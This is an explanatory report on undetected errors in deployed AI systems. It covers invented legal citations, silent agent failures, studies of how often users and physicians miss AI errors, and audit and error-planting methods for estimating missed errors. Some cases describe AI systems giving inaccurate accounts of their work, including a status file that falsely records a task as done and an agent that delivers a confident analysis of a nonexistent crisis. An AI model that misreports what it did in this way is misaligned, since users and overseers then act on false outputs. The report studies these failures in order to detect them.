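# Undetected errors in deployed AI systems and their effect on debugging and user trust

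## What is an undetected error, and how does it differ from a caught one?

An undetected error in an AI system is a wrong, incomplete or off-target output that the person or process relying on it has not recognised as such. A caught error is one that someone or something has recognised, even if nobody reports it. The same mistake can be either. Suppose a summary gives a contract's notice period as thirty days when it is actually ninety. The error is caught if the reader checks the clause and notices the mistake, but undetected if she plans around thirty days.

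Much of the research concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it to favour answers that a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores highly. They test it with evaluations, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and then deploy it (put it into service). Developers can use ratings, complaints and other records of use in the next round of training and testing. Evaluations before release leave many errors for users to find. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that developers run most of these evaluations in controlled settings that cannot account for real-world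 conditions.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) separates a fault (the cause, such as a bug) from an error (a bad internal state that the fault produces) and a failure (the point at which the service delivered to the user goes wrong). It calls an error "latent" until some message or signal indicates it. Writers on AI use "error" more loosely, for the wrong output itself. The 2004 paper uses "silent failure" for a system that delivers nothing at all, but recent work on AI uses it for a fault in a system that keeps running and raises no alarm while its outputs are wrong or worse than they should be, which is the sense used here. A detector can also flag a correct output, which is a false alarm.

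### What undetected errors look like

The familiar kind of undetected error is a false statement. In 2023 a New York attorney filed a brief citing six court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, points out that the attorney could not tell the invented case names from real ones on review, because the invented ones had the right form.

Omissions are harder to notice because there is no wrong statement to question. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), a study of 100,000 ChatGPT conversations, describes a user who corrects a factual mistake but does not notice that the system has also dropped one of her requirements. It also describes answers to questions the user did not ask. A tenant who wants to know how much notice she must give might receive an accurate account of how much notice her landlord must give, and fact-checking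 it would not reveal the mistake.

A system can also falsely report that a task is done. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant agent whose call to the language model failed during a weekly review job. A fallback script output leftover headings as the review, and the job's status file recorded that the model had run, because the script always wrote that line.

An undetected error can also occur outside the model, in the software that passes requests to it. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes such an error in a gateway, a program that routes requests to several model providers. When two processes served the same conversation, each read its history, added a turn, called the model and wrote the history back, and whichever wrote second erased the other's turn. The model then answered from an incomplete conversation, while the gateway returned the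 success code on every request. The user received a slightly worse answer, with nothing to connect it to a software bug.

### Undetected by whom?

Different observers miss different things. A reviewer with the source document open can spot a misquotation that the user can't. A monitoring program that tracks response times and error codes will register a crash before anyone complains, but it won't flag false sentences. A developer looking across thousands of conversations may find a pattern that no single user could see, but not know what any one of those users wanted.

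Cloud engineers have worked through a version of this problem. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Gray Failure*, describe virtual machines in Microsoft's Azure service that had lost their network connection while the failure detector went on receiving "heartbeat" signals by a local route that still worked. The detector registered a healthy machine, the customer had a useless one, and no recovery began until the customer reported it. Huang and colleagues call the mismatch "differential observability" and sort cases by what the user and the system's own observer each perceive:

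- If both perceive trouble, repair soon follows.
- If only the observer does, engineers can act before anyone suffers.
- If only the user does, that is gray failure.
- If neither does, they count no failure, or at most a minor latent one.

The final entry is reasonable for a disk or a network link, where a fault that affects no application does little immediate harm, but not for AI outputs. A fluent wrong answer can get past both the user and the monitor, so any account of AI errors must also compare the output with the facts or with what the user wanted. Wu makes much the same argument with a stranger case. A logging mistake put error messages where an agent's language model should have received research notes. The model turned them into a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the agent delivered the analysis to its user as a routine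 digest.

Bajaj defines an undetected failure relative to M, the set of measurements the observer is using. The variable δ equals 1 if at least one of these measurements falls outside its normal range while the system is failing, and 0 if none does. A failure is undetected when δ = 0, so adding a monitor can make it detected without changing any of the system's outputs. Bajaj also distinguishes incidental blindness, where a suitable monitor exists but nobody has installed it, from structural blindness, where no function of the available signals would reveal the failure. This distinction depends on how "available" is defined. Bajaj's example of structural blindness is a bug in a widely used training library, but a contributor found it by comparing the code with a published specification, which could count as an available signal.

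The observer is increasingly an AI system, because agents act on what their tools return. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated an explicit tool error as a problem in 91.3% of trials and a plausible but wrong value as a problem in 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the tool call had succeeded, so some of their responses to wrong values probably reflected a general tendency to report problems. The rate for wrong values was 32 percentage points above that baseline.

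An "invisible" failure, as Potts and Sudhof use the term, is not always an undetected error. They call a failed conversation invisible if the user gave no overt sign of a problem, and 79% of the failures they found were of that kind. Some of those users will have been fooled, but others may have noticed that the answer was bad and left without saying so.

An error is "undetected" if whoever relies on the output has not noticed it, unless a different observer is named. An undetected error may be caught later, and the time between when it occurs and when it is recognized is the detection delay. In Wu's incidents, errors went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days.

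### From error to repair

For an error to be repaired, somebody usually has to notice it, attribute it to the AI system and report it. The developer then has to reproduce it, diagnose the cause and fix it.

If nobody notices an error, the user acts on the output and none of the later steps begins. *RITE* (2026), a test of shopping agents built on ten different models, gives some idea of how much noticing helps. The models' task-success scores ranged from 0.716 to 0.827 when the tools worked correctly, and from 0.277 to 0.403 when a tool failed silently. When the corresponding failure came with an explicit error message, scores ranged from 0.507 to 0.564. The message gave the agent a reason to try something else, even though the tool was still broken.

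People can notice that something is wrong but blame the wrong cause. The British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which was ordinary software and not AI in the present sense, produced discrepancies that led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 sub-postmasters. Bajaj recounts that the audit process treated the system's output as true. Engineers also misattribute faults. Huang and colleagues describe storage or network faults that crashed customers' virtual machines. The detector attributed these faults to the computing side, and the teams then blamed one another because they lacked clear evidence. When a fault is misattributed, people try to repair the wrong thing and sometimes punish the wrong person.

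A user who recognises the AI's mistake and corrects it privately protects only herself. The developer receives no complaint, and the next user encounters the same error.

An error report is of limited use if the developer cannot reproduce the error, because they then have no way to test whether a proposed fix works. Reproducing errors in language models is difficult because, as Rao and colleagues observe, the same input can produce different outputs. Errors in conventional software can also be hard to reproduce. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault "elusive" when nobody can trigger it systematically, and they hold that most faults remaining in large, complex software are of this type. The vanishing conversation turns are an example, since they occurred only when two requests overlapped.

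Developers can fail to diagnose an error even when it recurs on schedule. An evening digest in Wu's system failed two days in a row with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" because a backup provider's free quota had run out. The provider's reply included this information, but three layers of software each discarded part of it, so a developer who looked no further than the final message could treat only the symptom.

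Fixes also fail, often because they are too narrow. Wu divides the causes of each incident into a trigger that sets it off, an amplifier that spreads it and a concealer that hides it, and traces every recurrence to a repair that dealt only with the trigger. In one case, a missing line of code was added in one place, and two days later the same omission was found in eight places. The evidence comes from a single system whose operators classified the incidents themselves, so the pattern is suggestive at best. Even an unrepaired error is less dangerous once the developer understands it and can warn people.

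Each step depends on the one before, so the probabilities multiply. If each of the six steps succeeded 80% of the time, about 26% of errors would be repaired (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). An error that recurs has more chances to be repaired. If it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to a repair each time it occurs, and the occurrences are independent, it has about a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a thousand occurrences. Often they are not independent, because an error that looks right to one user tends to look right to others for the same reasons.

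### The arithmetic of caught and undetected errors

The error rate, e, is the share of all outputs that contain an error, and the detection rate, d, is the share of those errors that are caught. Caught errors therefore make up e·d of all outputs, and undetected errors make up e(1 − d), the residual error rate.

In a hypothetical comparison, system A makes errors in 10% of its outputs, and its users catch 90% of those errors. System B makes errors in only 4% of its outputs, but its users catch just 25% of those errors.

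| Per 1,000 outputs | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 | 40 |
| Caught, e·d | 90 (9%) | 10 (1%) |
| Undetected, e(1 − d) | 10 (1%) | 30 (3%) |

B makes fewer than half as many errors as A. If users report the same proportion of the errors they catch, B also gets a ninth as many complaints. But three times as many of B's errors go undetected. Among the outputs that nobody questioned, about 1.1% of A's are wrong (10 of 910), compared with about 3% of B's (30 of 990). To bring that rate down to A's, users would need to catch 75% of B's errors.

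In ordinary use, users and developers don't see this table, only the caught errors. A caught-error rate of 1% could mean a true error rate of 1% if every error is caught, 4% if a quarter are, or 20% if a twentieth are. B's users therefore have reason to trust B more than A's users trust A, where trust means believing that a system will be right. They may also rely on B more, that is, use its output more, which people sometimes do without trusting a system.

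Whether B is the worse system depends on what each sort of error costs, and the costs differ in kind.

| | Caught error | Undetected error |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost | Mainly the user, who spends time checking and correcting | Whoever acts on the output, including people who never used the system |
| When | At the time of checking | Later, when the consequences arrive |
| Does it repeat? | Until a report leads to a fix, though a user who knows of it can take care | Yes, whenever the same conditions recur, with nobody on guard |
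| What the developer learns | That the error exists, if the user reports it | Nothing, or that the output seemed to satisfy |

The cost of an error can also shift from the user to the company that deployed the system. Air Canada's chatbot told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a reduced fare retroactively, under a policy that did not exist. Bajaj reports that a Canadian tribunal found the airline liable for his loss.

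With the figures above, and ignoring false alarms, B does more total harm than A only if an undetected error does on average more than four times as much harm as a caught one. That seems unlikely for birthday message suggestions, so B is the better choice there. In court filings, a caught error takes a few minutes with a legal database to deal with, while an undetected one can bring sanctions, so the ratio is far above four and A is safer despite its 90 visible mistakes.

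## How often do users miss errors, and why?

Ordinary records of use contain only the errors that users caught, so researchers estimate the detection rate, d, in two ways. Some search real conversations for failures that the user did not point out. Others plant errors in a piece of work, ask people to check it, and count how many they catch.

### 100,000 conversations with ChatGPT

Potts and Sudhof sampled 100,000 English-language conversations from WildChat and used AI models to label them. WildChat is a public collection of more than a million exchanges with ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, from April 2023 to May 2024. They counted 62,557 conversations in which something had failed. In 79% of those the failure was invisible, meaning the user didn't correct the system, complain or ask again. In 12% it was visible because the user did at least one of these. The other 9% were mixed,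 with the user objecting to one problem and letting another pass.

The labelling had two stages. Three models (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus and GPT-5.4) supplied signal tags, which are small observations such as "factual error", "silent assumption" or "user repeats request". An AI annotator then drew on the tags to judge whether the conversation had failed, whether the user had reacted, and which of eight patterns the failure fitted. Three patterns dominate:

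- In a walkaway, the user stops writing with the goal unmet and never says that anything went wrong.
- In a silent mismatch, the system gives a plausible answer to a question the user did not ask.
- In a confidence trap, the system states something false with complete assurance and the user does not challenge it.

In the remaining patterns, the conversation drifts away from the request, repeats the same answer, contradicts itself, or only partly recovers from a mistake. A catch-all category covers failures that don't fit any other pattern.

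Potts and Sudhof also used kappa (κ) to measure how well the annotators agreed. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

| What the annotators worked from | κ for type of failure (none, visible, invisible, mixed) | κ for pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Signal tags only | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Transcript only | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Both | 0.77 | 0.68 |

Annotators agree best when they start from the same tags, because the tags already contain most of the interpretation. When they work from the transcript alone, agreement is only moderate. For the walkaway, the most common pattern, κ drops to 0.16, little better than chance. The evidence of a walkaway is that the user wrote nothing more, and two readers can easily disagree about what that means.

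The first version of the study used a different sample and a stricter rule, counting a failure only where the annotator judged that the user's goal was not met. It found 29,640 failures in 168,563 conversations, or 18%, compared with 63% in the current version. The share of failures that were invisible hardly changed (78% in the first version), but the number of failures depends heavily on the method. Many of the failures counted in the current version may be faults that the user saw and did not mind, or would not have called failures.

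### What a silent user may have noticed

About 63% of the conversations consist of a single request and answer. The user had no chance to object within the conversation, so a failure there is invisible almost by definition, even if the user disliked the answer. Among conversations with more than one turn, the share of failures that are invisible falls to 50%.

If every failure in a single-turn conversation counted as invisible, these figures imply that about 58% of all failures came from single-turn conversations. Failures in longer conversations would be roughly 50% invisible, 29% visible and 21% mixed. So when users could react, they reacted to something in about half of the failed conversations and let at least one problem pass in about 70%.

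The 79% figure is too high as an estimate of how many errors users fail to notice, because it includes errors that users noticed but didn't mention. A programmer who sees that the suggested code will not run, closes the window and looks elsewhere leaves the same record as one who pastes the code into her project. The transcripts can't show how much too high the figure is. It is still a fair warning for developers who rely on complaints, since they learn nothing from either programmer.

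There is also little human evidence to check the labels against. For the first version, Potts and Sudhof each read 100 transcripts alongside the AI's analysis and judged the labels to be of high quality. They said the model consistently caught problems they tended to overlook. That fits their thesis, but they saw the labels as they read the transcripts, so their judgments were not independent. A blind comparison, in which people label the transcripts before seeing the AI's labels, would be stronger evidence.

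The conversations are also old for this field. To test newer models, Potts and Sudhof had GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 answer 2,000 single-turn prompts from WildChat. The annotator found failures in 41.7% of the original exchanges and in under 10% of those with the newer models. This improvement is larger than the first version of their paper suggested. For that version, they had Claude Opus analyse 1,044 failed conversations, attributed 91% of the failures at least partly to how the system and user interact, and estimated that 94% of those problems would persist in a more capable model. The re-run deserves more weight than the estimate because it tested actual answers.

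Most of the failures that remained in the re-run were again invisible by the study's definition, but no user read the new answers, so the re-run gives no information about d. Part of the apparent fall in the failure rate may also be due to errors that the annotator missed. Claude Opus 4.6 was both the annotator and one of the models under test, and a model is less likely to spot mistakes that it would make itself. In their first version, Potts and Sudhof acknowledged that their labels may have been good partly because the annotator was much more capable than GPT-4, and the re-run had no such gap.

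Of all the subjects, software development was most strongly associated with visible failures. Potts and Sudhof point out that many users in this field are experts and that mistakes are comparatively easy to verify. They suggest worrying more about the subjects in which users seldom complain.

### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers can measure how often users miss errors by planting the errors themselves, as Biro and colleagues (2025) did in a simulation with doctors. According to the PcMED Project's summary of the study, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they edited before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed 66.6% of the faulty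 drafts. At least 13 of the 20 missed each faulty draft, and only one physician corrected all four.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors in the drafts: a misspelt medication name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a blood clot, and the dismissal of a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug. Ketoacidosis is a life-threatening complication of diabetes, and five of 20 physicians flagged that error.

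Some physicians missed errors even in drafts they edited. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft without any edit, but at least 65% missed the error in it. So for each error, at least a fifth of the physicians changed something in the draft and left the error in place, which means that failing to read the drafts cannot fully explain the missed errors. Afterwards, 90% of the participants agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

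The experiment was small, with twenty doctors and four errors, and no real patient was at risk. Every participant worked from AI drafts, so the experiment did not measure how many of the same mistakes they would have made when writing their own replies. Still, it shows that review by a qualified person, on its own, can miss most of a system's serious errors.

Missing information seems to be at least as hard to catch. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) studies automated checkers for AI-written clinical notes and compares its results with an earlier experiment in which physicians reviewed notes without the source document. Those physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions. The best automated checkers did about as well. One setting caught 24.6% of omissions with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%, and another caught 36.9% with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. People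 have scored higher elsewhere, but on easier tasks. A note that leaves out an allergy can still read well, and a reviewer who was not in the consultation has nothing to check it against.

Errors that researchers construct may also be easier to find than those that arise in practice. On false statements, an automated checker in the same study scored 0.939 on errors its designers had made up and 0.827 on a set curated by physicians. If human reviewers show the same gap, experiments with planted errors overstate how well they find real ones.

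Expertise helps when an error calls for specialist knowledge. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026), a study of teams of AI agents, includes a pretest in which a programmer and two clinical psychologists looked for problems in a software specification, with no hint that it contained planted errors. Only the programmer flagged a weakness to SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands through an input field. All three noticed something wrong with a surveillance feature whose opt-out was hard to find. None explicitly identified a contradiction between real-time and batch processing, though the programmer raised a related concern. Three people are too few to establish a detection rate, but the pattern is what one would expect if expertise helps.

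Recognising a possible blood clot is well within a primary care doctor's competence, so a lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain why Biro's physicians missed the error. Readers who know enough to identify an error are still likely to miss it if nothing prompts them to apply that knowledge.

### Why people miss errors

Fluent writing removes one of the usual signs that a document may contain errors. Readers have long judged a document's accuracy partly by how well it is written, which works tolerably well for human authors because those who take care over their prose have often taken care over the facts. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluating AI output relied heavily on its length, formality and number of citations, all of which a language model can supply as readily for a false answer as for a true one. In an experiment reported in *What Large Language Models Know and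 What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025), longer explanations made participants more confident in a model's answers even when the added length did not improve accuracy.

Legal citations are an extreme case because their form is so regular. In *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026), Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who keeps a database of court decisions on AI-invented material, explains that a model can easily follow the template. No lawyer knows every past case, so lawyers have to look up a citation to know whether it is real.

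People weigh whether checking an answer is worth the time. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) asked 731 people across five experiments to find the way out of mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Participants accepted more wrong answers when the maze was harder to solve on their own. They accepted fewer when an explanation made the answer easy to check, or when a correct answer earned them more money. The researchers conclude that over-reliance is partly a choice about effort and not a fixed weakness of human judgement. If so, how often people detect errors depends on the task and the incentives as much as on the person.

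Users may avoid the effort of checking even after they learn that a draft contains errors. The Straits Times article describes an attorney in Louisiana who used Claude to produce a brief. A law clerk found invented quotations in the first draft. The attorney asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge then found seven quotations that were either absent from the decisions cited or misrepresented them.

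Attention also drops when a system is usually right, an effect known as automation complacency. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) demonstrated it in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, using a simplified flight simulator. Volunteers steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system watched for engine faults, and they were supposed to step in when it missed one. For some volunteers the system's reliability stayed constant, and for others it alternated between high and low. After about 20 minutes, the people with the constant system were catching far fewer of its failures. When watching for faults was their only task, volunteers did it well in both conditions. Complacency in this experiment therefore came from busy people attending to their other tasks instead of the gauges when the system's reliability stayed constant.

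Biro and colleagues suggest that their physicians may similarly have become less vigilant because most of the 18 drafts were sound. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not vary the proportion of faulty drafts to test it.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner did vary that proportion, for pictures instead of text, in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005). Observers searched cluttered images for tools, a task modelled on baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This is called the low-prevalence effect, and it occurs because observers who seldom find anything stop each search sooner, often before they would have reached the target. Unlike complacency in the flight simulator, the effect appears even when searching is the observer's only task, so taking away their other work won't remove it.

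In Biro's study, 22% of the drafts each physician reviewed contained an error. If readers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, as people do with targets in visual search, physicians using a system that errs in one draft in a hundred would miss more than two-thirds of its errors. But reading a reply for sense differs from searching for a hammer among other objects, so the effect may not be the same size.

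### Does a more accurate system lower the detection rate?

Complacency and low prevalence both suggest that d will fall as the error rate e falls. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) provides evidence of this. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications and gave some of the recruiters AI recommendations of higher or lower quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each application and were more inclined to follow its recommendation automatically. Their assessments were also less accurate than those of recruiters with the worse AI.

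That is a striking result, but it does not follow that better systems generally leave more undetected errors behind. Suppose that an improvement takes the error rate from e₁ to e₂ and the detection rate from d₁ to d₂. Since the share of outputs with an undetected error is e(1 − d), it rises only if

(1 − d₂) / (1 − d₁) > e₁ / e₂.

When a system makes fewer errors, undetected errors can become more common only if the share that users miss grows by a larger factor than errors fall. That growth is limited because the share cannot exceed 100%. If users catch 90% of errors at first, they miss 10%, and the missed share can grow at most tenfold. Once errors are ten times rarer, undetected errors cannot be more common than before, however careless users become. If users catch only a third, as Biro's physicians did, they miss two thirds, and that share can grow by at most half. Cutting errors by a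 third is then enough to guarantee that undetected errors do not increase.

The visual search experiment illustrates the usual case. If half of a thousand images contain a tool, observers who miss 7% of the tools overlook 35. If only ten of the images contain a tool, observers who miss 30% overlook three. Observers miss far fewer tools in the second set, even though they are much worse at finding them.

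A more accurate system can leave more errors undetected if users were catching nearly all the errors before and the improvement is modest. In the earlier comparison, system B makes errors 2.5 times less often than system A, but its users miss 75% of them instead of 10%, so three times as many errors go undetected. The risk from a somewhat better tool is therefore greatest where reviewers are careful experts.

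An improvement can also change which errors are left. The re-run by Potts and Sudhof gives a hint of this. They compared how often each signal occurred in the 2,000 original exchanges and in the same exchanges with answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Signal | Original answers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Drifts off topic | 74 | 0 |
| Conversation stalls | 167 | 8 |
| Answers without asking for needed clarification | 790 | 434 |
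| Makes an unstated assumption | 316 | 199 |
| Delivers more than the user asked for | 344 | 558 |

Faults that almost any user would notice have nearly disappeared, but unstated assumptions, which users can recognise only by comparing the answer with what they meant, have fallen by little more than a third. If this pattern holds generally, users will detect a smaller share of errors even if they stay as attentive as ever, because the remaining errors are harder to see. The evidence is weak, however, because annotators barely agreed on the last three signals in the table (κ between 0.10 and 0.21), and an answer that goes beyond the request is not always an error.

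Users could make up for some of this by checking selectively, but they are not good at predicting which outputs will be wrong.

### Invented citations found after the fact

Citation errors are unusually easy to count afterwards, because a cited work either exists or does not. The main record for the courts, Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, listed 1,455 decisions as of 17 May 2026. By 10 October the database had reached 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data. Among the American entries, Vaquill counted 14 involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 so far in 2026.

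The database includes only errors that were caught. With some exceptions where AI use was only alleged, it lists cases in which a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material. The growth could reflect more invented material, more checking by judges and opponents, or both. As Vaquill AI notes, nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged, so the count does not give a rate.

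Even opposing lawyers, who have every reason to look for mistakes in a filing, can miss them. The Los Angeles Times article *How a custody fight over an old dog showed why lawyers should* (2026) describes a California lawyer who filed a document with two invented citations. The opposing firm did not notice and cited the same cases in its own filings, including a draft order, which a judge signed. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, quoted in the article, guesses that thousands of such cases may have escaped notice.

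Missed errors can be counted more directly in scientific papers, because anyone can run a program over the reference lists after publication. GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses the 100 invented citations found in 53 of those papers. Three to five expert reviewers had read each of the 53. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined every paper from three major conferences on language processing in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 with at least one invented citation. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference.

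Topaz and colleagues searched almost 2.5 million biomedical papers for references to works that do not exist. They found such references in one paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026 (Retraction Watch, *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026). In total, they found 4,046 invented citations in 2,810 papers (*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, 2026).

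Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found much larger numbers using a different method in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They tried to match 111 million references from four collections of papers against bibliographic databases. Some references failed to match before ChatGPT existed, because of formatting errors or obscure sources, so they used the earlier failure rate as a baseline and attributed any increase to AI. They estimated that the four collections gained 146,932 invented citations in 2025 alone. The rate in August 2025 ranged from 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, a server for biology preprints (papers that authors post before peer review), to 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in the social sciences and law.

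Both audits cover PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical papers, but their counts differ widely. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented citations there for August 2025 alone, about twice as many as Topaz and colleagues confirmed in just over three years. Their different methods explain at least part of the gap. Topaz's team checked only references with a standard identifier, which excluded more than a fifth of the total, and an invented reference may well lack one. According to Practical Neurology, the team also estimated how many of its flagged citations were truly invented but not how many invented ones it missed. The team's figure is therefore best read as a minimum. The estimate from Zhao and colleagues depends on the assumption that only AI raised the share of unmatched references after 2022. They support this by showing that the rate is higher in fields and papers with more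 signs of AI-assisted writing, but this correlation cannot rule out other causes.

Zhao and colleagues also estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent citations submitted to arXiv, a large preprint server, got past its moderators. They then compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with the published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented citations were still there. Neither figure measures how well people detect false references when they look for them, because arXiv does not ask its moderators to audit reference lists and many journal reviewers probably assume that authors have read what they cite. The bioRxiv figure also excludes any paper that a journal rejected because of its references.

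Authors seem to catch some invented references. In experiments between 2023 and 2025, language models asked for references invented 19.9% to 91.4% of them, depending on the model and the field. The rates in finished papers are a small fraction of that, so authors must be discarding many invented references or taking few references from models in the first place. The audit cannot distinguish the two. Authors who let invented references through tend to be less experienced. Senior authors on affected papers had 27% to 73% fewer earlier publications than those on comparable papers, depending on the collection. Newcomers are less likely to know that a title in their own field does not exist, but they may also use AI more.

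Most affected papers contain only a few invented references among many real ones. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of arXiv papers in which up to a tenth of the references failed to match grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half failed grew by 0.1 percentage points. Spot checks are a poor defence against this pattern. If one reference in a list of fifty is invented, a reviewer who checks five at random has a 90% chance of missing it.

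## How can undetected errors be counted?

A developer can learn at most how many errors users caught from complaints, but the detection rate, d, also depends on how many they missed. If users complain about 200 wrong answers in March and 300 in April, the system may have got worse, users may have started checking more carefully, or the company may have moved the feedback button to a better place.

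Potts and Sudhof could estimate how many failures drew no complaint only because they also labelled the conversations without complaints. Any count of undetected errors needs information from a source other than complaints, and its accuracy depends on the assumptions behind that information.

### Auditing a sample of what nobody flagged

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs and users flag 200 of them, all rightly. The developer draws 400 at random from the other 9,800 and pays someone to check each one carefully. The auditor finds 12 errors, which is 3% of the sample, so about 294 of the 9,800 unflagged outputs probably contain an error. With N outputs, F of them rightly flagged, and k errors in an audited sample of n,

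undetected errors ≈ (N − F) × k / n

d ≈ F / (F + undetected errors).

Here d is 200/494, or about 40%, and the residual error rate is about 2.9%. These estimates are imprecise because they are extrapolated from only twelve errors. The 95% confidence interval, a range built to contain the true value in 95% of such audits, runs from about 170 to 510 undetected errors, which puts d between 28% and 54%.

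An audit that finds no errors still gives an upper bound on the error rate. If a share p of outputs contain an error, the chance that n randomly chosen outputs contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. The 95% upper bound is therefore about 3/n. If an audit of 400 outputs finds no errors, the bound is about 0.75%, or about 74 undetected errors in 9,800 outputs.

The rule also applies to detectors. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their company's ordering agent for a Singapore coffee brand, which had an automatic quality gate to catch errors. The gate passed all 100 test conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. Because the gate caught none of the 23, its detection rate is unlikely to be above 3/23, or 13%.

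*Frontier Lag* (2026) used an audit of this kind to estimate how many papers its literature search had missed. The search looked for academic papers that evaluate language models, and the researchers knew it would overlook those with none of its keywords in the title or abstract. They sampled 9,815 of 132,899 leftover records on related topics and estimated that the full pool held about 4,761 qualifying papers. The search had found 7,138 in the same categories, so its detection rate was about 60%. An AI pipeline decided which of the sampled papers qualified, so the estimate omits any that it wrongly rejected.

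Audits work badly when errors are rare. Chung, Krishnan and Kraska (2016), in *A Data Quality Metric (DQM)*, tried the method on a list of restaurants, some listed twice. Of 367,653 possible pairs of entries, 106 were duplicates. They drew four random samples of 2% of the pairs, and even with a perfect checker, the estimates depended heavily on the sample. A 2% sample contains about two duplicates on average, and each one found adds 50 to the estimate. About one sample in eight would contain none.

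The calculation also assumes that the auditor catches every error in the sample, but she will miss some too. If she catches only a third, as the physicians in Biro's experiment did, the 12 errors she found imply that the sample contains 36. The estimate of undetected errors then rises from 294 to 882, and d falls from 40% to about 18%. Her false alarms, however, inflate the estimate. If she wrongly marks 1% of correct outputs as errors, about four of the 12 are not errors.

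Chung and colleagues point out that a developer can have several experts scrutinise a small sample, but a small sample may not be representative. A large sample is more likely to be representative, but nobody can be sure that it was checked perfectly. In a second test on the restaurant list, paid online workers checked the samples, and the average estimate moved further from the truth as more workers took part. The extra workers were correcting earlier false alarms, which had apparently been offsetting duplicates that the samples missed.

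### Planting errors

A developer can measure a reviewer's detection rate by planting known errors for her to find. Gerald Weinberg proposed this for computer programs in *The Psychology of Computer Programming* (1971) and called it "bebugging". He borrowed the idea from SAGE, an American air-defence system whose operators watched radar screens for eight hours at a stretch, looking for aircraft that rarely came. The system put artificial aircraft on the screens to keep the operators alert, and could then calculate what share of them each operator had noticed. Weinberg mainly wanted to train programmers and reduce their overconfidence. Harlan Mills, at IBM, soon used planted faults to estimate how many real ones were left in a program.

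If reviewers find planted and real errors at the same rate, then

real errors ≈ real errors found × (errors planted / planted errors found).

Suppose reviewers find 12 of 20 planted errors, along with 30 real ones. If they are catching 60% of errors, there are about 30/0.6 = 50 real errors, and they have missed about 20. But 20 planted errors give only a rough measurement. Finding 12 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 39% to 78%, so the number of missed errors could be anywhere from 8 to 48.

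*To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker to look for mistakes in published AI papers. The checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 randomly chosen papers, and human researchers confirmed 263 of them. When the team inserted 90 mistakes of its own into papers, the checker found 60% of them. Dividing 263 by 0.6 gives about 438 mistakes in the 60 papers, of which the checker missed about 175. Without human confirmation, the 53 false alarms would have been counted as real mistakes, raising the total to about 527.

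This method's weak point is its assumption that reviewers find planted and real errors equally often. If the reviewers in the first example caught 60% of planted errors but only 40% of real ones, then the 30 real errors they found were out of 75, and they missed 45 rather than the estimated 20.

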